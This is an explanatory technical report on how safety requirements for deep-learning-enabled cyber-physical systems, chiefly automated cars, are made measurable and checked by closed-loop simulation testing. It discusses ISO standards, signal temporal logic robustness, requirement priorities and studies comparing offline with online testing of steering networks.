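# Safety requirements for deep-learning-enabled cyber-physical systems and how online testing checks them

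## What these systems are and what online testing does

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include cars that steer themselves, drones, ships, warehouse robots and electricity grids. NIST's *cyber physical systems*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, repeats the definition in the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 21840:2019, under which the computational and physical parts together define how the system behaves. The same steering command turns a car sharply on dry asphalt and hardly at all on ice, so testers cannot tell from the command alone whether the car was safe.

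In many of these systems, part of the software is now a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to example data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. A deep-learning-enabled system is a cyber-physical system in which one or more trained neural networks handle perception, planning or control. Many papers call it a "DNN-enabled system" (DNN stands for deep neural network). Engineers can rarely tell from the weights what such a network will do in a new situation, so they depend heavily on tests.

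Online testing runs the complete system as it interacts with its environment, usually a simulated one, and searches for situations in which the system breaks a requirement. A requirement is a condition on the system's behaviour, such as never hitting a pedestrian. Most published studies concern automated driving, where researchers use the term "ego vehicle" for the vehicle that the tested system drives, to distinguish it from other traffic.

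### Where the neural network sits

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, describe two designs for an automated car. In the first, a network handles perception by labelling every pixel of a camera image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, and a conventional software controller uses those labels to decide how to steer and brake. In the second, called end-to-end, a single network takes in the camera image and outputs the driving command. The three networks in their study are end-to-end, and each takes images from a front-facing camera and outputs a steering angle.

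Actual systems can fall between these designs. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) tested one such driving system, TransFuser, in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*. TransFuser combines a camera image with laser range measurements. Its network predicts the path the car should follow over the next few moments, and the system derives steering, throttle and braking from that path.

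Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) write in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that cars, drones and robots increasingly include language models, vision-language models and vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. They warn that a model's good benchmark scores do not show that the whole machine behaves correctly. Information can get lost or altered at each boundary between sensors, perception, planning and physical action. Collision avoidance also concerns objects, distances and time, whereas a perception network works on pixels. The system under test is therefore the complete vehicle or robot with all its software, wherever the network sits in it.

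### One step of the closed loop

A simulator divides time into short steps. For an end-to-end driving network, one step goes like this:

1. The simulator renders what the sensors would pick up at this moment, for instance the view from a camera on the dashboard.
2. The network receives the image and issues a command, such as a steering angle.
3. The simulator's physics model applies the command to the ego vehicle and moves the vehicle, and everything else that can move, forward by one step.
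4. The simulator renders the next image from the vehicle's new position.

Each image after the first therefore depends on all the commands before it. This is called a closed loop because the system's outputs change the environment, and so change its later inputs. Driving on a real road is also a closed loop, with the physical world in place of the simulator.

Small errors can add up in such a loop. Ul Haq and colleagues calculate that a steering error of about 2.5 degrees takes a car travelling at 30 km/h one metre off the centre of its lane in 2.7 seconds. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, and 22.5 × tan 2.5° is just under one metre. By the same arithmetic, an uncorrected error of one degree, always to the same side, moves the car 1.5 metres sideways after about 86 metres, or about ten seconds. In a simulated run they show, the network's error stayed below one degree on every image,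 but the car still strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane.

Feedback can also repair errors. If the car drifts left, the next image shows it left of centre, and a good driver steers back. The network can do the same only if it handles off-centre views well, and its training data may contain few of them. Developers often train driving and robot networks to imitate recordings of a human expert, who rarely drifts. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how a small error takes a robot into a state that is unlikely in the expert's demonstrations, where the network does worse and the next error is larger. Researchers call these compounding errors, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the observation back to work by Pomerleau in 1988.

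When a system imitates an expert by choosing from a discrete set of actions, such as chess moves, earlier theory shows that its errors grow at most polynomially with the number of steps. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study continuous actions, such as steering angles. They construct control problems in which the error during execution exceeds the error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds for every smooth, deterministic imitator, even when the physics by itself damps out disturbances. In the proof, the recordings fit two different physical systems, and a policy that imitates the expert well enough on the recordings destabilises one of them.

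That is a worst case. Sufficiently varied expert data removes the problem, and in their simulations, policies that commit to several actions at a time did much better. A particular car will not necessarily drift, but low error on recorded images does not by itself guarantee that it will stay in its lane over a long drive.

### Offline and online testing

Offline testing examines a neural network alone, on recorded or generated inputs that its outputs cannot change. For a steering network, the tester supplies a sequence of n images, each with a correct angle θ, and compares θ with the network's prediction θ̂. A bad prediction on one image does not affect the next image. A common summary of the errors is the mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ |θ − θ̂|.

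Online testing embeds the network in the complete system and runs that system in a closed loop with a simulated or real environment. Instead of an average steering error in degrees, the tester can record the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane, in metres, and see whether the car left the lane. Only online testing reveals failures caused by accumulated error. Most online testing uses simulators because testing on real roads is expensive and dangerous.

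"Online testing" has another meaning in web software, where "online" refers to a product already in use. In the survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), online testing happens after deployment and includes A/B tests, which split customers between an old and a new version and compare their responses. The two meanings overlap somewhat. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) describes tests in a "real or virtual application environment", which would cover a driving simulator, and also lists A/B testing as a common technique. This report does not cover experiments on live users.

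### Why one run must satisfy many requirements

A car in traffic faces several hazards at every moment, whereas a program that names the animal in a photograph has only one thing to get right per photograph. The car may be drifting out of its lane, closing in on the vehicle ahead and approaching a pedestrian who has stepped off the kerb, all at the same time, and any of these hazards can begin at any point in the journey. The car must also finish the journey, because one that avoids most collisions by never setting off is useless.

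Ul Haq and colleagues gave TransFuser six requirements. The ego vehicle should

- stay in its lane;
- not collide with other vehicles;
- not collide with pedestrians;
- not collide with fixed objects such as traffic lights and signs;
- reach its destination within a set time;
- obey traffic lights.

The time limit is a functional requirement because it concerns completing the task. The others are safety requirements, which exist to prevent harm. All six apply throughout the run, and they are largely independent. For example, a car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while following it through a red light, and a tester who checks only for collisions would miss the violation.

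### The test problem stated formally

The same paper states the search for violations as a mathematical problem, with these parts:

- d is the system under test, on board the ego vehicle.
- E = (X, K) is the environment. K holds the static elements, such as roads, buildings and trees. X holds the dynamic ones, such as other vehicles, pedestrians, weather and light.
- t = ⟨X¹, X², …, Xᴶ⟩ is a test case. It lists the values of all dynamic elements at each of the J time steps of the simulation.
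- R is the set of requirements, and r is one of them.
- v(r, d, E, t, j) is the degree of violation, a number that tells how near d came to breaking r at step j, or how badly it broke it.

Each requirement r has a threshold ε_r. The system violates r at step j if v(r, d, E, t, j) > ε_r. The whole run counts as a violation if this happens at any step, or equivalently, if the largest value over all steps, v_max(r, d, E, t), exceeds ε_r.

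Suppose a vehicle must stay at least two metres behind the one in front. The gap shrinks as the danger grows, so the tester can use, for instance, 1 divided by the gap in metres as the degree of violation. The threshold is then 0.5. If the gap is 8, 4 and 1.6 metres at three successive steps, the degree of violation is 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. The third value exceeds the threshold, so the vehicle has violated the requirement even if the gap widens a moment later.

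The aim is to find a minimal set of test cases such that v_max exceeds the threshold for as many requirements in R as possible. The set never needs more test cases than there are requirements in R, and it may need fewer because one test case can violate several requirements. Only the number of violated requirements counts, so a second, quite different way of hitting a pedestrian adds nothing to the result. The formula also doesn't measure how often a test case would occur on a real road. A successful test set therefore proves that failures exist, but not how many there are or how often they would occur.

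The test case t sets the traffic and the weather, but the ego vehicle's position, and therefore what its cameras record, depends on the commands that d issues during the run. The same t can be harmless for one driving system and end in a crash for another, so in practice the tester has to run the simulation to learn the value of v.

### Four difficulties

In *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) explain what makes a close variant of this problem hard. In their variant, a scenario describes the road, the weather and the paths of the other road users.

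These systems can face too many scenarios to test them all. In the 2021 study of steering networks, Ul Haq and colleagues described a driving scenario by 32 attributes, such as road type, vehicle speed and weather, and counted more than 2³² combinations of values. At five minutes per simulation, running them one after another would take about 40,000 years. Changes during a run add many more test cases. With ten possible changes at each step, twenty steps allow 10²⁰. *Torben et al.*, as cited in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), found simulation attractive for testing autonomous vessels too, but the scenario space is so large that software has to select the test cases.

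Simulation is slow because the simulator must move every object and render every scene in detail, and a more faithful simulator generally needs more time. Ul Haq and colleagues needed five to ten minutes to simulate one scenario with Pylot, a driving system made up of several neural networks. At that rate, one machine can complete at most 288 runs a day.

Those runs have to cover many independent requirements. Dividing 288 runs evenly among six requirements leaves 48 for each, which is very few when there are billions of possible tests. Testing each requirement separately also wastes information, since a run meant to cause a collision may bring the car close to running a red light, which a tester looking only at collisions will miss.

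Some requirements may be impossible to violate. If a driving system stops at every red light the simulator can present, all 48 runs spent on traffic lights are wasted. The tester cannot know this beforehand, and an unsuccessful search looks the same whether violations are rare or don't exist. The search should therefore be able to shift effort to other requirements while it runs, instead of following a fixed division of the budget.

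Both 2022 papers add a practical restriction. An outside supplier often builds the neural networks and gives no access to their internals, so the tester has to find violations using only the system's inputs and outputs.

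## Writing safety requirements that a test can measure

The formal test problem starts from a finished set of requirements, each with a degree of violation v and a threshold ε_r. Writing that set is a large part of the work, and a search cannot find violations of a requirement that is missing from it. Engineers must turn a hazard, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, into a number that a program can compute from a simulation log.

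### From a hazard to a requirement

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents the whole chain for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead and estimates the time to collision, meaning the time until impact if the car and the object both keep their current speed and direction. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one and some further checks pass, SMIRK brakes at full power.

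A hazard workshop identified two ways in which SMIRK could hurt someone. It could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something else, such as a traffic cone, which the developers call ghost braking. They rated both hazards by how severe the harm would be and how well the driver could still prevent it. Missing a pedestrian would probably be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. One system requirement covers both hazards by stating that SMIRK shall brake "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent", where "only if" rules out ghost braking.

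This requirement applies within SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The developers kept the domain very small so that they could complete a safety argument for it:

- single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, with clear lane markings;
- a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic;
- at most one pedestrian, standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h;
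- clear daylight with the sun overhead.

A SMIRK failure in a snowstorm therefore does not violate the requirements. Neither does a failure involving a person lying on the road, because the developers designed SMIRK only for upright pedestrians. The simulated car may well hit that person, but the run would still pass under the written requirements.

### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

For cars, the main standard for this kind of analysis is the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 26262 series. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for instance when a short circuit disables the brake controller. Engineers define the system, identify situations where a malfunction could cause harm, and classify the resulting hazardous events. They then set safety goals and derive functional safety requirements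 from them, along with criteria for validating the result. The standard excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken.

That exclusion leaves out much of what can go wrong with a neural network. A network can fail to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes while every chip and cable works as designed. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers such cases. The standard addresses unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" in a component's performance or in the specification itself. SMIRK's restriction to upright pedestrians is an insufficiency of specification if people sometimes lie on the roads where it is to operate. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver, but not cyberattacks or deliberate abuse.

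Under ISO 21448, developers identify hazards, specify acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, and look for conditions that could trigger an insufficiency. They then evaluate both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Most of the online testing in this report falls under this standard, because the simulated car usually has no defect but handles a situation badly.

ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from December 2018, and ISO 21448 is in its first, from June 2022. Both are under revision. The twelve-week ballot on a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, has a start date of 14 October 2026. In the new edition of ISO 26262, the title of Part 3 is to change from "Concept phase" to "Product development at the item level", according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute. The next edition of ISO 21448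 is further off, as ISO opened a study of a working draft in July 2026. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* supplements the two standards with a framework for AI functions, which includes deriving their safety requirements.

### Traffic rules

Traffic law supplies further requirements, as airspace rules do for drones and aircraft. But legislators wrote traffic law for people, who tolerate vague wording. The German road traffic regulation (StVO) requires drivers to keep a "large enough" distance from the vehicle ahead, and a program needs a precise definition of "large enough".

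*SanDRA* (2025) uses a safe-distance rule that a car satisfies exactly when its gap to the vehicle ahead exceeds a threshold, d_safe, which depends on both vehicles' speeds and the follower's reaction time. The paper describes a driving system in which a language model makes the decisions. The system enforces traffic rules through a separate formal check because the model might misread a rule that appears only in its prompt.

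Simple mechanics gives one such threshold. Suppose the leading car, at speed v_lead, brakes to a standstill, and the follower, at speed v, reacts after a delay t. Both decelerate at rate a. The follower needs vt + v²/2a to stop and the leader covers v_lead²/2a, so

d_safe = vt + (v² − v_lead²)/2a.

With a delay of one second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², two cars travelling at 72 km/h need a gap of 20 metres. If the leader travels at 54 km/h instead, the follower needs 31 metres. The threshold therefore changes during a run, and a fixed limit of two metres suits only very slow traffic.

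Safe distance is a convenient requirement to test because the rule already concerns a quantity. *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) argues that people can apply traffic rules reliably because the rules rest on topology, such as which vehicle is on which road, and need no accurate comparison of speeds. Such rules are awkward to test because, by themselves, they give only a yes or a no. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reviews earlier attempts to put rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, into logic. The few that produced graded scores covered basics such as staying in lane, speed limits and safe distance, but not overtaking or the zipper merge, where vehicles from two lanes take turns merging into one.

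### The six TransFuser requirements as numbers

Ul Haq and colleagues used quantities from the CARLA simulator to score the six requirements for the TransFuser driving system as follows.

| Requirement | Measured quantity | Violated when | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | distance relative to the lane centre | the car leaves its lane | graded |
| Hit no vehicle | distance to the vehicle in front | the distance is zero | graded |
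| Hit no pedestrian | distance to the pedestrian | the distance is zero | graded |
| Hit no static object | distance to objects such as traffic lights and signs | the distance is zero | graded |
| Arrive in time | distance to the destination | the car has not arrived when the time is up | graded |
| Obey traffic lights | whether CARLA reports an infringement | it reports at least one | yes/no |

For the graded requirements, they scale each distance d to lie between 0 and 1 and use 1/d as the score. The score is 2 when d is 0.5 and 100 when d is 0.01. When d is zero, they set the score to 1,000,000, which is too large for the car to reach without a violation.

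The formula suits the three collision requirements, where a shorter distance means more danger. The paper also applies it to the distances from the centre of the lane and from the destination, where it looks wrong. Taken literally, it would give the top score for a lane violation to a car driving exactly along the centre line, and the top score for lateness to a car that has just arrived. Presumably the program measures something else, such as the distance to the edge of the lane, but this is not clear from the printed definition. Anyone reusing these scores should check that the score for each requirement rises with the danger.

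Traffic lights get a yes/no score because of a limitation in CARLA. A car that stops just before the line and a car a kilometre away both score 0, so the score cannot guide a search towards a violation. With access to the position of the stop line and the state of the light, a tester could grade this requirement too. While the light is red, the score would be the car's remaining distance to the line, and it would become negative once the car has crossed. This score would still need careful interpretation, because a car that stops ten centimetres before the line has behaved perfectly but appears very close to a violation.

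Testers also choose the thresholds. With a collision threshold of zero, a car that passes five centimetres from a pedestrian meets the requirement. A tester who finds that unacceptable has to write a stricter requirement.

### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Writing a separate scoring formula for each requirement is laborious and error-prone. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things change over time, offers a systematic way to do it. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives the examples "always stay in lane" and "eventually turn left". In basic temporal logic, such a statement is either true or false of a run. Signal temporal logic is a variant for signals with real-number values, such as speed or distance, and its operators can include time limits.

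Each formula also has a robustness value, a number whose sign shows whether the run satisfied the formula and whose size shows by how much. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, characterise it as a signed distance to violation. A program computes it from the inside of the formula outwards:

- "x is at least c" has the value x − c;
- "not A" has the value of A with its sign reversed;
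- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values;
- "A or B" takes the larger;
- "always A" takes the smallest value of A over the period in question;
- "eventually A" takes the largest.

A requirement might state that the gap to the vehicle in front is always at least 2 m. If the gap, measured once a second, is 8, 5, 3, 1.5 and 4 m, subtracting 2 gives 6, 3, 1, −0.5 and 2. The robustness of an "always" requirement is the smallest of these values, so here it is min(gap − 2) = −0.5, which means the car broke the requirement by 0.5 m. Robustness falls as danger grows, so a tester who wants a degree of violation reverses the sign, which gives a v_max of 0.5 and a threshold ε_r of 0.

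A requirement's time limit is written as an interval on the temporal operator. "Within 120 seconds, the car gets to within 5 m of its destination" is an "eventually" statement over the interval from 0 to 120 seconds. Its robustness is 5 minus the car's shortest distance to the destination, in metres, during that interval. If the car gets no closer than 35 m, the robustness is −30. Arriving ten seconds late doesn't change this value, because the formula covers only the first 120 seconds.

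Operators can also be nested. Suppose a brief lapse is acceptable, as long as the gap returns to at least 3 m within two seconds whenever it drops below 2 m. "Whenever A, then B" means "always (not A, or B)". In the same run, the gap drops below 2 m only in the fourth measurement. There "not A" has the value −0.5, while the gap of 4 m a second later gives B the value 4 − 3 = 1. "Or" takes the larger value, which is 1, and no other measurement gives a smaller value, so the whole formula has the value 1. The run that broke the first requirement by 0.5 m satisfies this one by 1 m, so the choice of formula determines whether the tester reports a failure.

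Some reasonable requirements can't be expressed in signal temporal logic. Chalupa and colleagues discuss one in which a signal must settle after a disturbance. Within 10 time units, it must start an 8-unit stretch in which it stays within 0.5 of some constant level. The level isn't fixed in advance, so the formula needs the condition "there is some value r such that ...", which signal temporal logic can't express. Chalupa and colleagues use a richer logic that can. In their example, the signal still ranges from 1.75 to 3.0 in its calmest 8-unit stretch. The best level is the midpoint, 2.375, from which the signal deviates by up to 0.625. This exceeds the limit by 0.125, so the robustness is −0.125.

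### Scores in different units

Robustness has the same unit as the quantity the formula measures, so when a formula combines several quantities, the result can depend on the choice of units. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 2 m and a speed of at most 50 km/h. If its gap is 2.5 m and its speed is 47 km/h, the margins are 0.5 and 3. "And" takes the smaller value, so the gap looks critical. If the gap is measured in centimetres instead, its margin becomes 50 and the speed looks critical, even though the car's behaviour is the same.

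Chalupa and colleagues note that such a mixed value has no direct physical meaning and suggest first dividing each quantity by its known operating range. If the gap can vary between 0 and 50 m and the speed between 0 and 100 km/h, the margins become 0.01 and 0.03, so the gap is the critical part regardless of the units.

*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) has an example with larger numbers. ("Falsification" is the usual term for searching for a run with negative robustness.) The requirement is that the speed stays below 50 for ten seconds or the engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute (rpm) within thirty seconds. Speed can range up to 120 and the engine up to 4,800 rpm. If the speed peaks at 5 and the engine at 1,000 rpm, the two parts have robustness values of 45 and −1,700, and "or" takes the larger, 45. If the engine instead reached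 2,746 rpm, its value of 46 would determine the result, even though 46 rpm is about one per cent of the engine's range and the speed's 45 is nine tenths of its largest possible margin. A search that uses only the combined value would then get no information from changes in speed. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) calls this kind of masking "the scale problem".

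Rescaling doesn't always prevent masking. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) reports a test on a requirement that limits both speed and engine revolutions. Multiplying the speed values by ten made the two comparable in scale, but the search tool then focused on the engine limit, which was impossible to break, and never broke the speed limit. The paper's solution is to score the two parts separately and let the search learn which one to pursue. Keeping six separate scores for TransFuser avoids masking in the same way. Normalising still matters there, because Ul Haq and colleagues' method steers each run towards whichever unbroken requirement currently has the highest score.

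The same pattern works for machines other than cars. The limits in this table are illustrative and come from no standard.

| Machine | Safety requirement | Its robustness | Functional requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | always at least 3 m from any obstacle | smallest distance − 3 m | within 10 minutes, come within 1 m of the landing pad |
| Automatic taxiing of an aircraft | always within 5 m of the taxiway's centre line | 5 m − largest offset | within 8 minutes, reach the runway entrance |
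| Robot arm beside a worker | whenever the worker is closer than 0.5 m, move at 0.25 m/s or less | smallest value over time of max(distance − 0.5 m, 0.25 m/s − speed), after normalising both | within 20 seconds, place the part within 2 mm of its target |

The robot arm's safety requirement mixes metres with metres per second, so it needs normalising even though it is a single sentence.

### Requirements that conflict

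Normalising puts two margins on the same scale but doesn't account for how much each requirement matters. A margin of a tenth is more serious when the requirement is to avoid hitting a pedestrian than when it is to arrive on time. This difference becomes important when a system can't satisfy both requirements. For example, a car that brakes at every shadow avoids hitting anyone but arrives late. SMIRK's two hazards conflict in the same way. If the developers raise the level of certainty required for braking, the system will brake less often for pedestrians who aren't there, but it will also miss more real ones.

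Ul Haq and colleagues treat their six requirements as independent and count a test as successful if it violates any one of them. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, object that many requirements depend on one another, such as completing the route and avoiding collisions. They look for scenarios that violate several requirements at once. On another driving system, Interfuser, they compared a search that averages the requirements' scores with equal weights to one that keeps the scores separate. The two were about equally effective in many cases, but the violations found by averaging tended to be more severe, while separate scores produced more violations and a wider variety of scenarios.

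Averaging a car's scores across requirements is a reasonable way to guide a search, but a poor way to judge behaviour. Suppose each requirement is scored from 0 (kept) to 1 (the worst possible violation). One car waits for a pedestrian to clear the road and arrives late, scoring 0 for distance and 0.6 for lateness. Another squeezes past the pedestrian and arrives on time, scoring 0.3 for distance and 0 for lateness. With equal weights, the second car has the better average. Giving distance three times the weight of lateness reverses the order, but a car that scores 0.1 for distance and 0 for lateness would still beat one that scores 0 for distance and 0.9 for lateness.

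Engineers can rank the requirements instead. In a rulebook, each rule has a violation score and the rules have an order of priority. To compare two runs, engineers check the highest-priority rule first and move down only if the runs tie. The car that waited now ranks higher, however late it arrives. The order may be partial, so engineers can leave two rules unranked when they have no good reason to put one above the other.

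Under strict priority, the smallest violation of a higher-ranked rule outweighs any number of violations of lower-ranked rules. If the top rule is never to come within two metres of a pedestrian, a car on a busy shopping street may have to stand still all afternoon, and this counts as correct under the ranking. The thresholds of high-priority rules therefore need more thought than the rest. Testers also need the ranking to interpret failures. If a simulated lorry blocks the only road for the whole run, any law-abiding car will be late, and without a ranking, testers can see from the log only that the car failed to arrive in time.

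### From the vehicle to the network

All the requirements so far concern the whole vehicle or robot. The team that trains the neural network needs a target of its own, and deriving one is harder than it looks. SMIRK's developers set six performance targets for the pedestrian recognition component, which apply once the radar reports a time to collision below four seconds. Four of them are:

- the network misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m;
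- it reports at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 m in more than one of the five;
- it places each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position.

Whether a 7% miss rate is safe depends on how the misses are distributed across pedestrians. The camera delivers ten images a second. If misses were independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten would be 0.07¹⁰, or about three in a trillion. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because successive images show the same person in the same clothes against much the same background. In the worst case, the network recognises 93 out of 100 pedestrians in every image and never recognises the other seven, so SMIRK drives into seven people even though the miss rate is still 7%.

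The target for five-image sequences partly deals with this. It is also stricter than it looks, because even with independent misses, a 7% miss rate would produce two or more misses in about 4% of sequences, and the target allows only 1%. To meet it, the network could miss at most about 3.3% of pedestrians.

The timing of a miss also matters, but a miss rate weighs all misses equally. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds and needs 24 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². If a pedestrian is standing in the road, SMIRK therefore has nearly three seconds, or about 28 images, in which a single detection can still prevent the collision, provided the other checks pass without delay. Misses early in that period do no harm unless they continue to its end.

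The practical effect of an error-rate target also depends on the rest of the system. At ten images a second, a false positive rate of 0.1% per image would produce 36 false positives an hour if the network examined every image. SMIRK runs the network only when the radar has detected something on a collision course, so the actual number should be far lower. The same error rate could therefore be acceptable in SMIRK but intolerable in a car without radar.

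*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* takes its 93% accuracy target from an example in a published guideline for assuring machine learning. The developers then checked the target in a feasibility analysis and in tests of the whole system. They did not work back from a tolerable number of deaths to a tolerable miss rate, and it is not clear that anyone could without knowing how the misses cluster. They cite Willers and colleagues, who stress that accuracy metrics cannot establish safety analytically. The four-second limit comes from an earlier braking system, and the developers confirmed it by calculating braking distances.

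An end-to-end driving network never outputs whether it has detected a pedestrian, so there may be no miss rate to limit. Its developers could limit the steering error instead, but the network whose small errors added up in the 2021 study of steering networks would have met a one-degree limit.

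## Deciding what must be tested in the loop

After quantifying the requirements, a tester still has to choose whether to check them offline or in the loop. Testing a network offline, on recorded images, is fast, whereas Ul Haq and colleagues needed up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate some driving scenarios. Offline tests could save most of that time if they showed which scenarios would end in a violation.

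Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues first compared offline and online testing in 2019, using two steering networks (*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*). Their 2021 study added a third network and raised the number of scenarios from 50 to 90.

### Three steering networks in 90 scenarios

The networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, come from a 2016 competition run by the online course provider Udacity and are now of historical interest. Their developers trained them on 33,808 images of real driving, about 28 minutes at 20 images a second. On Udacity's separate test video, Ul Haq and colleagues measured mean absolute errors of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees respectively.

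They then used PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, and chose 90 scenarios so that every pair of attribute values, such as snow and a curved road, occurred at least once. They tested each network twice per scenario. In the offline test, the network predicted a steering angle for each image from a drive that the simulator had steered, and the researchers averaged the errors. In the online test, the network steered the car, and they recorded the car's largest distance from the centre of its lane.

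The online pass mark was about one metre off centre, which was considered safe on the basis of expert knowledge. The matching offline mark was a steering error of 2.5 degrees. By the study's calculation, an error of that size takes a car one metre off centre in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The speed was chosen as the slowest on the study's normal roads, and the time as a conservative figure for a driver's reaction time when braking.

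This calculation treats a steering error as a heading error, as if the car drove straight on while pointing 2.5 degrees away from the lane. A car whose front wheels are 2.5 degrees off follows a curve instead. If its axles are 2.7 metres apart, it ends up about 4 metres off course after the same 2.7 seconds. If the 2.5 degrees refer to the steering wheel, and the front wheels turn a fifteenth as far, the car ends up less than 0.3 metres off course. Ul Haq and colleagues found no explicit statement of the unit in Udacity's data and adopted another group's interpretation. The offline threshold is therefore a rough convention, though they report that halving it changes the counts but not the conclusion.

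| Network | Passed both tests | Failed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the run passed offline but the car strayed too far from the lane centre in the online test. The two exceptions were close to both pass marks, and both were on short roads that ended before the car had drifted a full metre.

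Across the three networks, there were 270 pairs of offline and online tests. The car failed online in 224 of them, or 83%. Of the 194 pairs in which the network passed offline, the car failed online in 150, or 77%, so an offline pass made an online failure only slightly less likely. An offline failure was more informative, since 74 of the 76 pairs with one also had an online failure. The online failure rate was this high partly because the networks were trained on a short real-world video and then tested in simulated rain, snow and fog. A more capable driving network would produce different proportions.

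Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which offline testing would be enough. They used a program that learns if-then rules from the scenarios' attributes, then ran more scenarios to check each rule. No rule predicted agreement between offline and online results with more than 71% accuracy. The best rule applied to Chauffeur on straight roads with paved surroundings. The whole study took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

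Some rules for predicting disagreement did better. On curved roads, Autumn's offline and online results disagreed 95% of the time, so a tester would know to simulate those roads. But the rule didn't carry over to Chauffeur, which steered badly on curves in both modes, so its results tended to agree there. Learning the rules for a new network would take many of the online runs they were meant to avoid.

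### Whether small errors explain the failures

Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the missed failures to small errors that add up. Their example is the run described earlier, in which the steering error was below one degree on every image. However, they measured that error on images from a drive steered by the simulator's autopilot. Once the network took over and the car began to drift, the camera recorded different views, on which the network may have made larger errors. A small, persistent error would explain the run, but a network that steers accurately from the lane centre and badly from anywhere else would explain it equally well.

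Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) raise this objection in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, a replication of the original two-network study. They also object to averaging the error over a whole run. If a network is off by half a degree for 27 seconds and by 10 degrees for the next three, its average error is 1.45 degrees, so the run passes the 2.5-degree limit even if the car leaves the road.

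For their own experiment, they used the Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled car, on an 11-metre track, and a simulated copy of both. They trained new versions of two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, for each environment. To cause failures, they corrupted the camera images during the drive, for instance with fog, blur or noise. Each network then had 18 scenarios in which the car left the road and 18 from an undisturbed lap.

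In the failing scenarios, they measured the error only over the last three seconds before the car left the road (63 images). These images had no recorded correct steering angle, so for each one they found the most similar training image from the same part of the track and used the human driver's steering angle from that image.

| Car | Network | Failing scenarios with a high offline error | Undisturbed scenarios with a low offline error | Agreement |
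|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 94% |
| Simulated | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Physical | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 83% |
| Physical | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% |

Averaging the steering error over whole simulator runs, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, missed 11 of 18 failures for Autumn and 9 of 18 for Chauffeur. In most of these failures, the error was plainly large just before the car left the road, so how it is measured matters a great deal.

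Stocco and colleagues conclude that offline results are highly correlated with real failures. That is true of their measurements, but a tester can't use them to avoid online runs, because they cover the last three seconds before a failure, which nobody can identify until the car has failed. The images also come from a drive that the network itself steered, so this is not offline testing in the usual sense. All the failing scenarios had corrupted images and all the others had clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show how large the offline error would be when a car drives through fog without failing.

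The physical car also produced nine false alarms, in which the offline error was high but the car stayed on the road. Stocco and colleagues examined the four from the Autumn network and found that it had often just driven in a different style from the human, which an offline test counts as an error. In one bend, the human steered about 10 degrees to the right, while the network steered the full 16 degrees and stayed on the road.

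### Open-loop scores of current driving models

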